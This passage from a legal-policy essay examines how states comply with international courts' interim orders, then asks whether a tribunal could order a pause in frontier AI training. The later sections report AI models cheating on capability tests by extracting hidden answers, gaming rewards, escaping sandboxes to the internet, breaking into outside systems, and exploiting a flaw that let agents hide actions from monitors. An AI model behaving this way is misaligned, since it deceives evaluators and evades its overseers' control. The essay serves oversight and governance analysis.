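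The breach itself cost Nicaragua little. The judges considered their declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy for any non-material injury and refused, by 12 votes to 4, to make Nicaragua pay Costa Rica's legal costs for the second request. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million for environmental damage and related expenses, and in 2018 the judges awarded it $378,890.59, which Nicaragua paid within weeks. The award compensated Costa Rica for the unlawful work on its territory and included no penalty for disobeying the order.

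### The *Arctic Sunrise*, 2013

In September 2013 Greenpeace activists tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Russian forces boarded their ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, the next day and detained the 30 people aboard. The ship flew the Dutch flag, so the Netherlands began arbitration under UNCLOS and asked ITLOS to order the detainees' release. Russia answered that it had excluded disputes about certain law enforcement activities when it joined UNCLOS, and it did not attend the hearing.

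On 22 November ITLOS voted 19 to 2 to order Russia to release the ship and the detainees and let them leave the country once the Netherlands had posted a €3.6 million bond. The Netherlands provided a bank guarantee within a week.

Russian courts had begun to grant the detainees bail a few days before the order, but Russia did not let the foreigners leave. In December the Russian parliament passed an amnesty that covered them, and they went home by the end of the month. The ship left Murmansk on 1 August 2014, more than eight months after the order. Russia treated these releases as a matter of its own law and never accepted that it was carrying out the order.

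The arbitrators found in August 2015 that Russia had breached the order by failing to release the ship and crew as required and to file a report. In 2017 they awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. Russia had refused to take part in the arbitration as well, but it settled with the Netherlands in 2019 and paid €2.7 million. A government that rejects a tribunal's authority may therefore still pay something, though here it took almost six years and the Netherlands accepted half the award.

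### How often states comply

The published counts put compliance with the ICJ's interim orders at roughly half. Beamguard, citing a 2023 study by Alexianu, reports that states have complied about 50 per cent of the time since LaGrand and that the rate is falling. A March 2026 post on Völkerrechtsblog puts substantive non-compliance, meaning disobeying what the order required rather than failing to send in a report, at around 50 per cent of cases since 2001.

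Neither article lists its cases or explains how it counts partial compliance, which can change the result considerably. Someone who looks only at outcomes could count the *Arctic Sunrise* as partial or late compliance, because the people and the ship eventually left, but the arbitrators counted it as a breach. The San Juan River dispute is one failure if counted by case, but counting by order gives one breach and one order that the court did not find Nicaragua had breached. *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (Vosloo, 2024) is more detailed. It is a Leiden University dataset that covers May 1947 to the end of 2023 and was built to study the effect of LaGrand.

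Phan (2019) found that states had implemented an overwhelming majority of law of the sea decisions, and that permanent members of the Security Council had complied even after losing cases they had not agreed to. These findings cover final decisions as well as interim orders, so they are not directly comparable with the ICJ figure. States also have more reason to accept a final ruling, because it ends the dispute. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, names the domestic need for a definitive solution as one of four causes of compliance with ICJ judgments, and an interim order cannot meet that need.

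The mix of cases also affects the ICJ's compliance rate. In *The LaGrand effect*, Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026) studied every request for provisional measures up to the end of 2024. They found that since LaGrand the judges have granted fewer requests in full and more in part. The judges have also become markedly stricter in cases without fighting or an imminent threat to life. A larger share of orders therefore probably comes from wars, where governments are least likely to comply. If so, the 50 per cent rate understates how often states obey orders in disputes about rivers, fish or oil, but nobody has published a separate rate for those.

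### What the states that obeyed had in common

The table compares the five main cases with the four in this section. The costs are rough judgments.

| Case | Respondent at hearing? | Cost of obeying | Did the order repeat its promises? | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries Jurisdiction, 1972 | No | High: giving up the new zone for now | No | Yes | Iceland ignored it |
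| Nuclear Tests, 1973 | No | High: stopping or moving weapons tests | No | Yes | France tested until September 1974 |
| Southern bluefin tuna, 1999 | Yes | Moderate: loss of extra catch | No | Poorly: states reported their own catches | No public finding |
| MOX plant, 2001 | Yes | Low: talks and information | No: promises recorded only | Partly | No finding of breach |
| Johor Strait, 2003 | Yes | Low at first | Yes | Yes, for the revetment | Study completed; promise apparently kept |
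| Pulp mills, 2006 | Yes | None | No order; promises recorded | Not applicable | Nothing to obey |
| San Juan River, 2011 and 2013 | Yes | Low: staying out of a small wetland | Partly | Yes, by satellite | Breach of the 2011 order |
| *Arctic Sunrise*, 2013 | No | Moderate: releasing ship and crew | No | Yes | Breach; late release |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire, 2015 | Yes | High: no new wells for 29 months | No | Yes, for new wells | No breach found |

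Compliance correlates most closely with taking part in the hearing. The three respondents that stayed away, Iceland, France and Russia, all disobeyed, while only Nicaragua is known to have disobeyed after appearing. But absence probably causes little of the disobedience. The three stayed away because they had already rejected the court's jurisdiction, and sending a lawyer would not necessarily have changed their policy. An applicant can still treat a refusal to appear as a warning that it may need other kinds of pressure.

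Cost alone does not fully explain whether states comply. Ghana stopped drilling new wells at considerable expense, whereas Nicaragua broke an order that only required it to stay out of a small wetland. What the respondent can still do under the order may matter more. Ghana could keep developing the oil field it had already paid for. France could not continue its atmospheric tests without risking a breach, and Iceland would have had to suspend a policy it had gone to great lengths to defend.

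The 1972 and 1973 orders also date from before LaGrand, when a government could still argue that the ICJ's orders were only advisory. Nicaragua and Russia could not make that argument when they disobeyed later orders, so a binding rule is clearly not enough to secure compliance.

An interim order that repeats the respondent's own promises seems to help when the respondent has a practical reason to keep them. Singapore wanted to continue building, and it could as long as it left the revetment alone. Nicaragua had told the judges it would send no troops, yet it established a military presence in the area. An assurance gives the applicant a clear standard to cite, but judges should not assume that a government will keep a promise merely because it was made in court.

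Iceland and France disobeyed their orders even though others could see the breaches. Visibility helped Costa Rica more, because the satellite images gave it the evidence for a second order within two months, before the trench reached the sea. When an order relies on the respondent's own figures, the respondent may appear to comply only because nobody else can check them. Nobody found that Japan had disobeyed the tuna order, but later market reviews cast doubt on the catches it had reported.

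## Which court could order a state to pause AI training

In every earlier case where judges ordered measures, they could point to some prior consent by the respondent, even if it refused to attend. A state that asked a court to interrupt another state's frontier AI training run (the computation that produces or further trains one of the most capable AI models) would also need to show that the other state had consented. It would struggle to do so in December 2026, because companies train most of these models in the United States and China, and neither country has accepted a court's authority over AI.

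### General acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction

The broadest form of consent is a declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general. It could cover an AI dispute without an AI treaty, because the applicant could rely on states' customary duty not to let activities on their territory significantly harm other states. The applicant must usually have made a declaration too. Australia's declaration, for example, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, covers only disputes with states "accepting the same obligation".

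Rachkov, in *Следует консолидировать все споры в одном международном суде*, counts 75 declarations accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice among the 193 UN members. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has one in force.

| State | General acceptance | Consequence for an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Withdrawn in 1986, after Nicaragua sued | Needs a treaty clause or American agreement to the case |
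| China | None | Needs a treaty clause or Chinese agreement |
| France | Withdrawn in 1974, after the nuclear tests cases | Same at the ICJ, but EU members can use the EU's court |
| United Kingdom | In force, with exclusions | Must give six months' notice; Commonwealth states cannot sue |
| Canada | In force, with exclusions | Canada can add an exclusion at any moment |

The United Kingdom is the best prospect, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the British declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction excludes disputes with any country that is or has been in the Commonwealth, which rules out claims by Canada, Australia, India and Ireland. It also requires six months' written notice of a claim. In that time, a training run could finish, and the British government could amend its declaration to exclude AI.

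A government can protect a policy from ICJ litigation in advance, as Canada did. In 1994 it excluded disputes over its enforcement of fishing rules in the north-west Atlantic from the court's jurisdiction, and the next year it seized a Spanish trawler there. Spain sued, and in 1998 the ICJ found that it had no jurisdiction. Canada's declaration, also in the Dutch Treaty Database, still lets it add exclusions with immediate effect.

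The nearest precedent for an AI case is probably the Marshall Islands' attempt in 2014 to sue all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the other six cases never began. In 2016 the judges dismissed the remaining three, finding that no legal dispute existed because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough to those governments beforehand. Britain introduced its notice requirement the following year. A state worried about a training run should therefore protest formally and early, although the protest would also alert the other government, which could then change its declaration to block the case.

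An applicant can also file without the respondent's consent and invite it to agree. Mali did this in September 2025 over a drone shot down near its border with Algeria. Algeria did not agree, and Rachkov notes that the court never put the case on its list.

### Clauses in existing treaties

Some older American commercial treaties give the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes. In 2018 Iran used one to obtain provisional measures against American sanctions, and the United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty. These treaties mainly protect trade and the other country's nationals and property. An applicant would have to present a training run as an injury to its companies, which would be a strained argument if its concern were a danger to everyone.

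UNCLOS binds China, Britain and France, but not the United States. ITLOS has advised that greenhouse gas emissions can pollute the sea, so a coastal state could in theory sue over the emissions of data centres. The judges might order a state to limit those emissions, but they would probably not stop a training run on the ground that the resulting model might be dangerous. In the Sea Lion case they refused to act on an environmental claim that depended on who owned an island, a question outside UNCLOS, and AI safety is even further from the convention.

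France is the only major host state already subject to a court with strong interim powers. The Court of Justice of the European Union can order a member state to stop an activity and fine it for disobeying. In May 2021 it ordered Poland to stop mining at the Turów coal mine while it heard a Czech complaint. Poland kept mining, and in September the court imposed a fine of €500,000 a day, which the European Commission later collected by withholding EU funds. However, the court can enforce only EU law, and the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

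### The AI agreements of 2024 to 2026

The most developed AI treaty is the framework convention of the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of European states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it. Under article 29, parties in a dispute must seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". They can ask the conference of the parties to help them settle, but neither side can take the other to court without its agreement.

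The convention would hardly apply to a training run. It does not cover national defence, and it lets states leave out activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under the research exclusion, states still have one relevant duty, to exchange information "as appropriate" about risks, including those that arise in research. This duty resembles the first task in the MOX order, but there is no court to enforce it.

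The White House accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). No foreign government is a party, so no state could bring a case against another under it.

The US–China dialogue on AI does not allow adjudication either. Both governments said its purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), and they agreed on a channel for reporting incidents.

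Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the same summit Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. A government with that policy is unlikely to accept a court that could stop its companies' AI training.

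On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its aims as cooperation and global governance, and mentions no court or power to stop a training run. An article on Völkerrechtsblog proposes giving such an organisation authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor AI. That would help an applicant, because a breach of an agreed standard is easier to prove than a future danger.

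### What a treaty to halt training might provide

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to prevent superintelligent AI, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered models that already existed when the treaty was drafted, such as DeepSeek-R1, which by the paper's estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

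The proposed treaty's dispute article is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention and sends disagreements to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. This suits a treaty meant mainly to let those two countries check each other, but it would serve a third country badly, because its complaint about an American or Chinese training run would go to a body that includes the accused government.

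The draft treaty has a substitute for urgent court orders. Inspectors and equipment would monitor the data centres continuously, and if its technical body could not rule out that the chips were being used for prohibited work, the operator would have to power them off. The Executive Council could also acquire the means to disable chips remotely. Uncertainty would count against the operator, as Ireland wanted it to count against the United Kingdom in 2001, and the states would have agreed to that rule in advance.

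Legal writers have so far focused more on rules and verification for AI than on interim orders. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Their approach would also help a court, because an order to pause training would be of little use if nobody could tell whether the training had stopped.

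### What article 290(5) offers a treaty drafter

If an AI treaty sent disputes to arbitration, a training run could finish before the parties had appointed their arbitrators. The treaty's drafters could address this by copying article 290(5) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets a standing tribunal order provisional measures while the arbitral tribunal is being formed. The orders in the Southern Bluefin Tuna and MOX Plant cases were made this way, about six weeks after the claims began.

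A drafter who borrowed the procedure would have to make several choices:

- **Consent.** States would need to accept the procedure when they join the treaty, because few would accept it once a dispute had begun.
- **The tribunal.** ITLOS has experience of deciding within a month, and its Statute lets other agreements give it jurisdiction. Lawyers could dispute whether that extends to subjects unrelated to the sea, so a new standing panel might be safer.
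- **The harm.** UNCLOS protects the marine environment for its own sake. An AI treaty could do the same for public safety, so that an applicant need not show that a model still in training threatens its own particular rights.
- **Exclusions.** UNCLOS lets states exclude disputes over military activities. Frontier models have military uses, so the same exclusion in an AI treaty might cover nearly every training run that mattered.
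- **Other treaties.** The drafter should state that the procedure applies whatever other treaties provide, because the tuna arbitrators found an implied exclusion in a clause that did not mention UNCLOS.

The 1995 agreement on fish stocks set a precedent for extending the procedure to countries outside UNCLOS, since it applies the procedure to all its members, including the United States. But a member that has not joined UNCLOS can declare that ITLOS may not order measures without its consent. A US government willing to sign an AI treaty would probably ask for the same exemption, and the tribunal would then be unable to stop a training run that the government wanted to continue.

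### Orders against states when companies do the work

Private companies run most frontier training, but this would not by itself prevent a case. Companies also built the Uruguayan pulp mills and drilled Ghana's oil wells, and in both disputes the applicant sought an order against the state that had authorised the work and could have stopped it.

A government that does not license training runs may have no legal power to halt one quickly. If ordered to do so, it would have to find or create that power, which could take longer than the run. American courts would be unlikely to enforce such an order. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that an ICJ judgment about Mexican prisoners on death row was not directly enforceable in the United States without legislation. Texas executed one of them, José Medellín, that August, about three weeks after the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent the execution.

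A treaty could instead bring companies before the tribunal directly. UNCLOS already does this for seabed mining, which is how NORI, a company, obtained its order in July 2026. Developers could accept a tribunal's authority as a condition of a training licence, but governments would first have to introduce licences.

A government that stops a company's training may also face a claim from the company's foreign investors. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) describes an investment treaty case in which the Chinese owner of a Dutch chipmaker is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands after the Dutch government intervened on national security grounds. A treaty that authorises emergency pauses should therefore protect governments that carry them out from such claims.

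### The case against using courts

Even a court with jurisdiction might be the wrong body to pause AI training, because a fast order would still take six weeks. An inspector with the power to have the chips switched off could stop training the same day, and two governments that trust each other enough could agree to a pause within hours. Either Washington or Beijing could request one through their incident channel, though the other would not have to accept.

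Secrecy is harder to work around. To show that a particular run is dangerous, an applicant would need the developer's test results and some account of how it trains its models, which the respondent would treat as commercial and military secrets. The ICJ can ask for documents but cannot force a state to hand them over. When Britain withheld naval orders as secret in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the judges drew no conclusions against it from the refusal. Treaty inspectors need less information, because power use and network traffic can indicate whether chips are training a model without revealing the model.

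Governments also resist judges most strongly on national security. France ignored the ICJ over its nuclear tests, and in 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution, supported by 11 of the 15 members, that called for compliance with the court's judgment in Nicaragua's favour. In November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. A government that sees AI this way would treat an order to pause training as an order to give up part of its defences.

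The respondent state could argue that an order against it alone could shift the danger elsewhere, because a court binds only the parties to the case. The catch limits in the Southern Bluefin Tuna cases, for example, did not bind other fishing nations. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. To avoid this problem, an applicant would have to sue every leading country at once, and each would need to have consented to the court's jurisdiction.

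Middle powers have another option that doesn't need US or Chinese consent. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and safety tests before release. More than 30 political leaders have backed closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Market access gives these countries influence over what companies sell, but much less over a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

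The best argument for a court is that it can hear a case from a country with no influence over the United States or China. Inspectors act under rules that governments have agreed on, and negotiators can pause a training run only if the government in charge of it is willing. If both powers were content to continue, a small state would have no other way to obtain a binding decision. That state would still need a treaty that both powers had joined, so a court would be more useful to support an inspection system, by settling disputes over whether an inspector's finding requires a halt, than to replace it.

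## A worked example: an interim order on a frontier AI training run

This example uses a hypothetical treaty in which a group of states gives a standing tribunal jurisdiction over AI disputes. The treaty obliges each member to halt a training run once the model shows a dangerous capability. It also copies article 290 of UNCLOS, but replaces "serious harm to the marine environment" with "serious harm to public safety".

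The treaty needs a measurable threshold, so suppose a model crosses it when it can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, with a 50% success rate. State A complains that a developer in state B has crossed the threshold and is still training. B's evaluators disagree. The 40-hour figure is arbitrary, but evaluators have already had trouble determining whether a model has crossed a threshold of this kind.

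### Three measurements of one model

In June 2026 the American developer OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

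The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Against a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 | 5 to 40 | Below, though the interval reaches the line |
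| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Above, but the interval starts well below |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | Not given | Far above, and beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. It also judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. If A sued on these facts, METR's conclusions would support B, even though METR also produced A's best figures.

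Much of this dispute is about what counts under the treaty, since both sides could accept the same transcripts. B would say that a model that copies the answer has not shown it can do the work. A would reply that a model able to find and exploit flaws in its own test is dangerous whatever its score. A's argument is strong if the treaty is about hacking and weak if it is about long software projects. A tribunal could interpret the treaty, but it would normally leave this question to the merits stage, so the drafters would do better to specify the scoring method in the text.

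A could also question the evaluator's independence, as Japan's counsel did with Beddington in the tuna case. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR understood that the staff were checking for secrets, and it did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

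A would have a much easier case if the developer agreed that its model had crossed the line. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Four days before that announcement, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards at the Critical level, which the company judged it had, whereas the example treaty calls for a halt. B would argue that good safeguards remove the danger, so the treaty should state whether safeguards affect the duty to halt.

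### Rights, harm and urgency

A's right comes from B's duty to halt. Wolfrum doubted in the MOX case that every duty in a large treaty gives each member a matching right, so the treaty should say that any member can demand a halt. The judges must then decide how closely to examine the facts. If they ask only whether the treaty gives A the right it claims, as the special chamber did for Côte d'Ivoire, A meets the test. If they ask whether B is plausibly violating that right, A needs evidence that the model has exceeded the treaty's limit. It has under two of the three scoring methods, which is probably enough for plausibility.

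A can argue that the prejudice would be irreparable because its right to a halt disappears once training ends. Argentina made a similar argument about the pulp mills and lost. But Argentina was defending a right to consultation before construction, whereas the halt is the main obligation under this treaty.

To show serious harm, A would cite what unreleased models have already done. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access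 to real computer systems during testing.

These incidents are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but weak evidence of harm on the scale that would persuade states to sign such a treaty. A would have only forecasts of harm on that scale. B could also point out that METR found OpenAI's detection of the cheating reassuring, because it suggests that the company would catch worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they could have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

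Urgency is the easiest test for A to meet. Unlike the slow pollution that Ireland feared, a training run can finish in a few months, so the event A fears would probably happen before the arbitrators could act.

### Whether an order could arrive in time

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists training times for several very large models: 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1 and 90 for Grok 3, the newest, which dates from February 2025. It estimates that frontier training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, if a run took 90 days in early 2025, a comparable frontier run would take about 165 days by December 2026. Epoch AI expects the growth to stop once runs last around nine months, because a developer would then gain more by waiting for better chips and methods.

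In the five cases, the order came 24 to 70 days after the request. The table assumes that A learns of the disputed test two-thirds of the way through the run and acts the same day.

| Event | 90-day run | 165-day run |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | Day 60 | Day 110 |
| Order at the MOX pace, with no waiting period | Day 84 | Day 134 |
| Order at the MOX pace, after article 290(5)'s two-week wait | Day 98 | Day 148 |
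| Order at the pulp mills pace | Day 130 | Day 180 |

With the two-week wait, even the fastest order would come after a 90-day run had finished. The order would still have some use, because developers continue to train a model after its main run, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

Developers can act much faster than tribunals. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, while smaller ones went ahead. Its pause after the September incident lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.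 The two-week and 11-day pauses were both shorter than the time ITLOS took to issue its quickest order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning.

These pauses would help A by showing that a halt is feasible. B could also offer to pause at the hearing, and the judges could record that promise and order B to keep it, as they did with Singapore's promise about the revetment. But a developer decides when its own pause ends, so the order should require the pause to last until someone else has checked the model.

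The presidents of the ICJ and ITLOS can already call on the parties not to do anything before the hearing that would defeat a later order, but they cannot compel them. The treaty could also make such a call binding for two or three weeks and drop the waiting period.

### Five draft orders

| Outcome | Draft wording | What A must prove | What B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "The tribunal orders no measures and records B's promise to warn A before the developer enlarges the run." | Nothing, because A has failed to show a real and imminent risk | Nothing for now, though it trains at its own risk |
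| Information and joint monitoring | "B shall give a joint team the test transcripts and weekly figures for the computation used, and report any escape from a test environment within a day." | That B has a duty to cooperate and the risk is more than trivial | Some secrecy, and the computing power that monitoring uses |
| Expert evaluation | "Five evaluators shall test a saved copy of the model. They shall report on the scoring dispute within 14 days and on the whole question within 60. B shall halt the run if they find that the model has crossed the line." | That harm cannot be excluded and B's own assessment does not settle the matter | Control over who tests the model, and the run itself if the report goes against it |
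| Freeze on new runs | "B shall ensure that no developer begins a new frontier training run. Runs already under way may finish." | A real and imminent risk from the next run | Time on its next generation of models |
| Compute ceiling | "B shall ensure that no model receives more than 3.5 × 10^26 operations of training in total." | A real and imminent risk of serious harm from larger models | Every larger model while the order lasts |

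If the tribunal required a real and imminent risk, it would probably refuse to halt the run on METR's evidence. With no order in place, B could breach only its recorded promise, and A might learn of the breach only from B. A refusal could also leave A unprotected if the danger became clearer later, because A might have only a few weeks to return to the tribunal, less than it takes to get a second order. Argentina had over a year to return to the ICJ before the Orion mill started up.

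Joint monitoring can use existing systems. OpenAI says it aims for its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and that staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the joint team received the same alerts, A could learn of an escape within hours.

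A false or incomplete report would be harder to notice than a missing one. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The order could also fail as Ireland's did, by telling A about a risk without stopping it. B would fear that A's experts were there to copy its methods.

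The expert evaluation fits the evidence best, because the experts could answer a narrow question quickly. They would fix the flaws that let the model cheat, clarify the instructions and run those tasks again. The higher figures would be closer to the truth if the model then completed the long tasks without cheating, while B's 11.3 hours would seem about right if it failed them. Fourteen days is tight but plausible, since OpenAI, with full access to the model, took 25 days to answer a broader question about Astra.

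B would breach this order most visibly by refusing access or delivering the model late, and the evaluators would report either to the tribunal. The larger danger is that B complies and the tests are still inconclusive. The model keeps changing while the evaluators test an older copy. METR also saw it reason about the test environment, so its behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour elsewhere. The tasks may also be too short to measure it, and the evaluators would then report another interval from 13 hours to 11,400. The order should therefore specify what happens if they cannot reach a conclusion. A short pause while they make harder tasks would be fair, because it would burden B little and keep B from gaining by an inconclusive test.

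A freeze on new runs, modelled on the Ghana order, suits this dispute badly because A fears the run already under way. In Ghana's case, drilling the existing wells had already caused the damage. A freeze makes sense only if the danger lies in the next, larger model. OpenAI's August decision to hold its largest run and continue with smaller ones shows that a developer can see the risk that way.

The parties would also argue over what counts as a new run. In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards, then resumed from an earlier saved copy with changed training tasks. B would call such a restart a continuation and A might call it a new run, much as Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire disagreed over deepening the well Nt07. The order should define a run by the model and the total computation it receives.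 Inspectors could then check for breaches at the data centres. But a developer that expected a freeze would have a reason to start its next run early.

A ceiling avoids that argument because it counts all training of the same model, but the judges would still have to choose a number. The tuna judges used the last catch total that all three governments had accepted. The equivalent here is the largest run that A had not objected to, and the draft uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 as an illustration. A much lower figure would amount to a complete halt. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose a limit of 10^24 operations. Between 50 and 100 models had probably passed that limit by mid-2025, and a run at Grok 3's average pace would reach it in about six hours.

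The number chosen also determines whether anyone could detect a breach. In a monitored data centre, inspectors could take power and network readings and rerun parts of the work that the operator declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that checks like these let permitted work continue, and it treats a complete shutdown of the chips as very costly. Outside monitored sites, satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

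Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At the same efficiency, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would break a 10^24 ceiling in little more than a day but would need over a year to reach Grok 3's total. A ceiling set at Grok 3's total is therefore much easier to enforce, at least until developers can combine many small sites into one run. That is a real possibility, because Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them.

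A ceiling on computation also weakens with time. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, so after twelve months a model trained at the ceiling could be as capable as one that would have needed three times the computation when the order was made. If the order lasted as long as the MOX order, the ceiling would do almost nothing to limit capability by the end.

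### Where the comparison with mills, wells and fish breaks down

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights. Deleting them would be easier than dismantling a working factory, which the ICJ would not order Uruguay to do in the pulp mills case. But deletion might not fully undo the training run, because the developer could keep a hidden copy and its staff would remember what they had learned.

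The lasting knowledge gives A its best argument for irreparable prejudice. As with Côte d'Ivoire's exclusive knowledge of its seabed, the loss would be permanent, because no judgment could make B's researchers forget a training method that worked. However, the same argument would also apply to small experiments, which produce much of this knowledge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate by Barnett that developers found about half of the innovations used in two leading models with fewer than eight H100-equivalent chips. It also notes that some of the most important innovations work differently at large scale, so researchers cannot test them properly without large runs. A halt would deny B those results without affecting the rest of its research.

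Scher concludes that a durable halt must cover research as well as computing power. He lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and automated review of code. Governments would need to agree to most of them in the treaty, because a tribunal could not invent such a system in a month.

Training also differs from deployment, much as building a mill differs from running one. That distinction weakened Argentina's case in 2006, but it helps B less after the incidents of 2026, because models caused trouble before release. A tribunal could still use it to choose a less burdensome measure, barring release and internet access while letting training continue in isolation, as OpenAI did when it resumed work on 1 October. Isolation can fail, however. The Tribune reported that OpenAI's own agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet during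 tests of the new defences, although the company has since fixed the flaws they found.

A pause would also damage B's property far less than a shutdown would have damaged Ghana's. Idle oil equipment decays, but a developer can save a copy of the model and continue later, as Anthropic did after discarding three days' work. The chips can do other jobs in the meantime. B would therefore have a much weaker case than Ghana that physical damage made the order an undue burden. B would still lose time, and OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

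A badly drafted halt could also stop useful safety work, so an order should exempt testing by default. Many of OpenAI's Astra workloads remained paused in August while it moved them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. A halt might also speed up repairs. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could game.

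B's strongest argument is that its rivals would keep training if it stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused its riskier training, so a company's public position is a poor guide to what it is doing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also withdrawn an earlier promise to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace itself.

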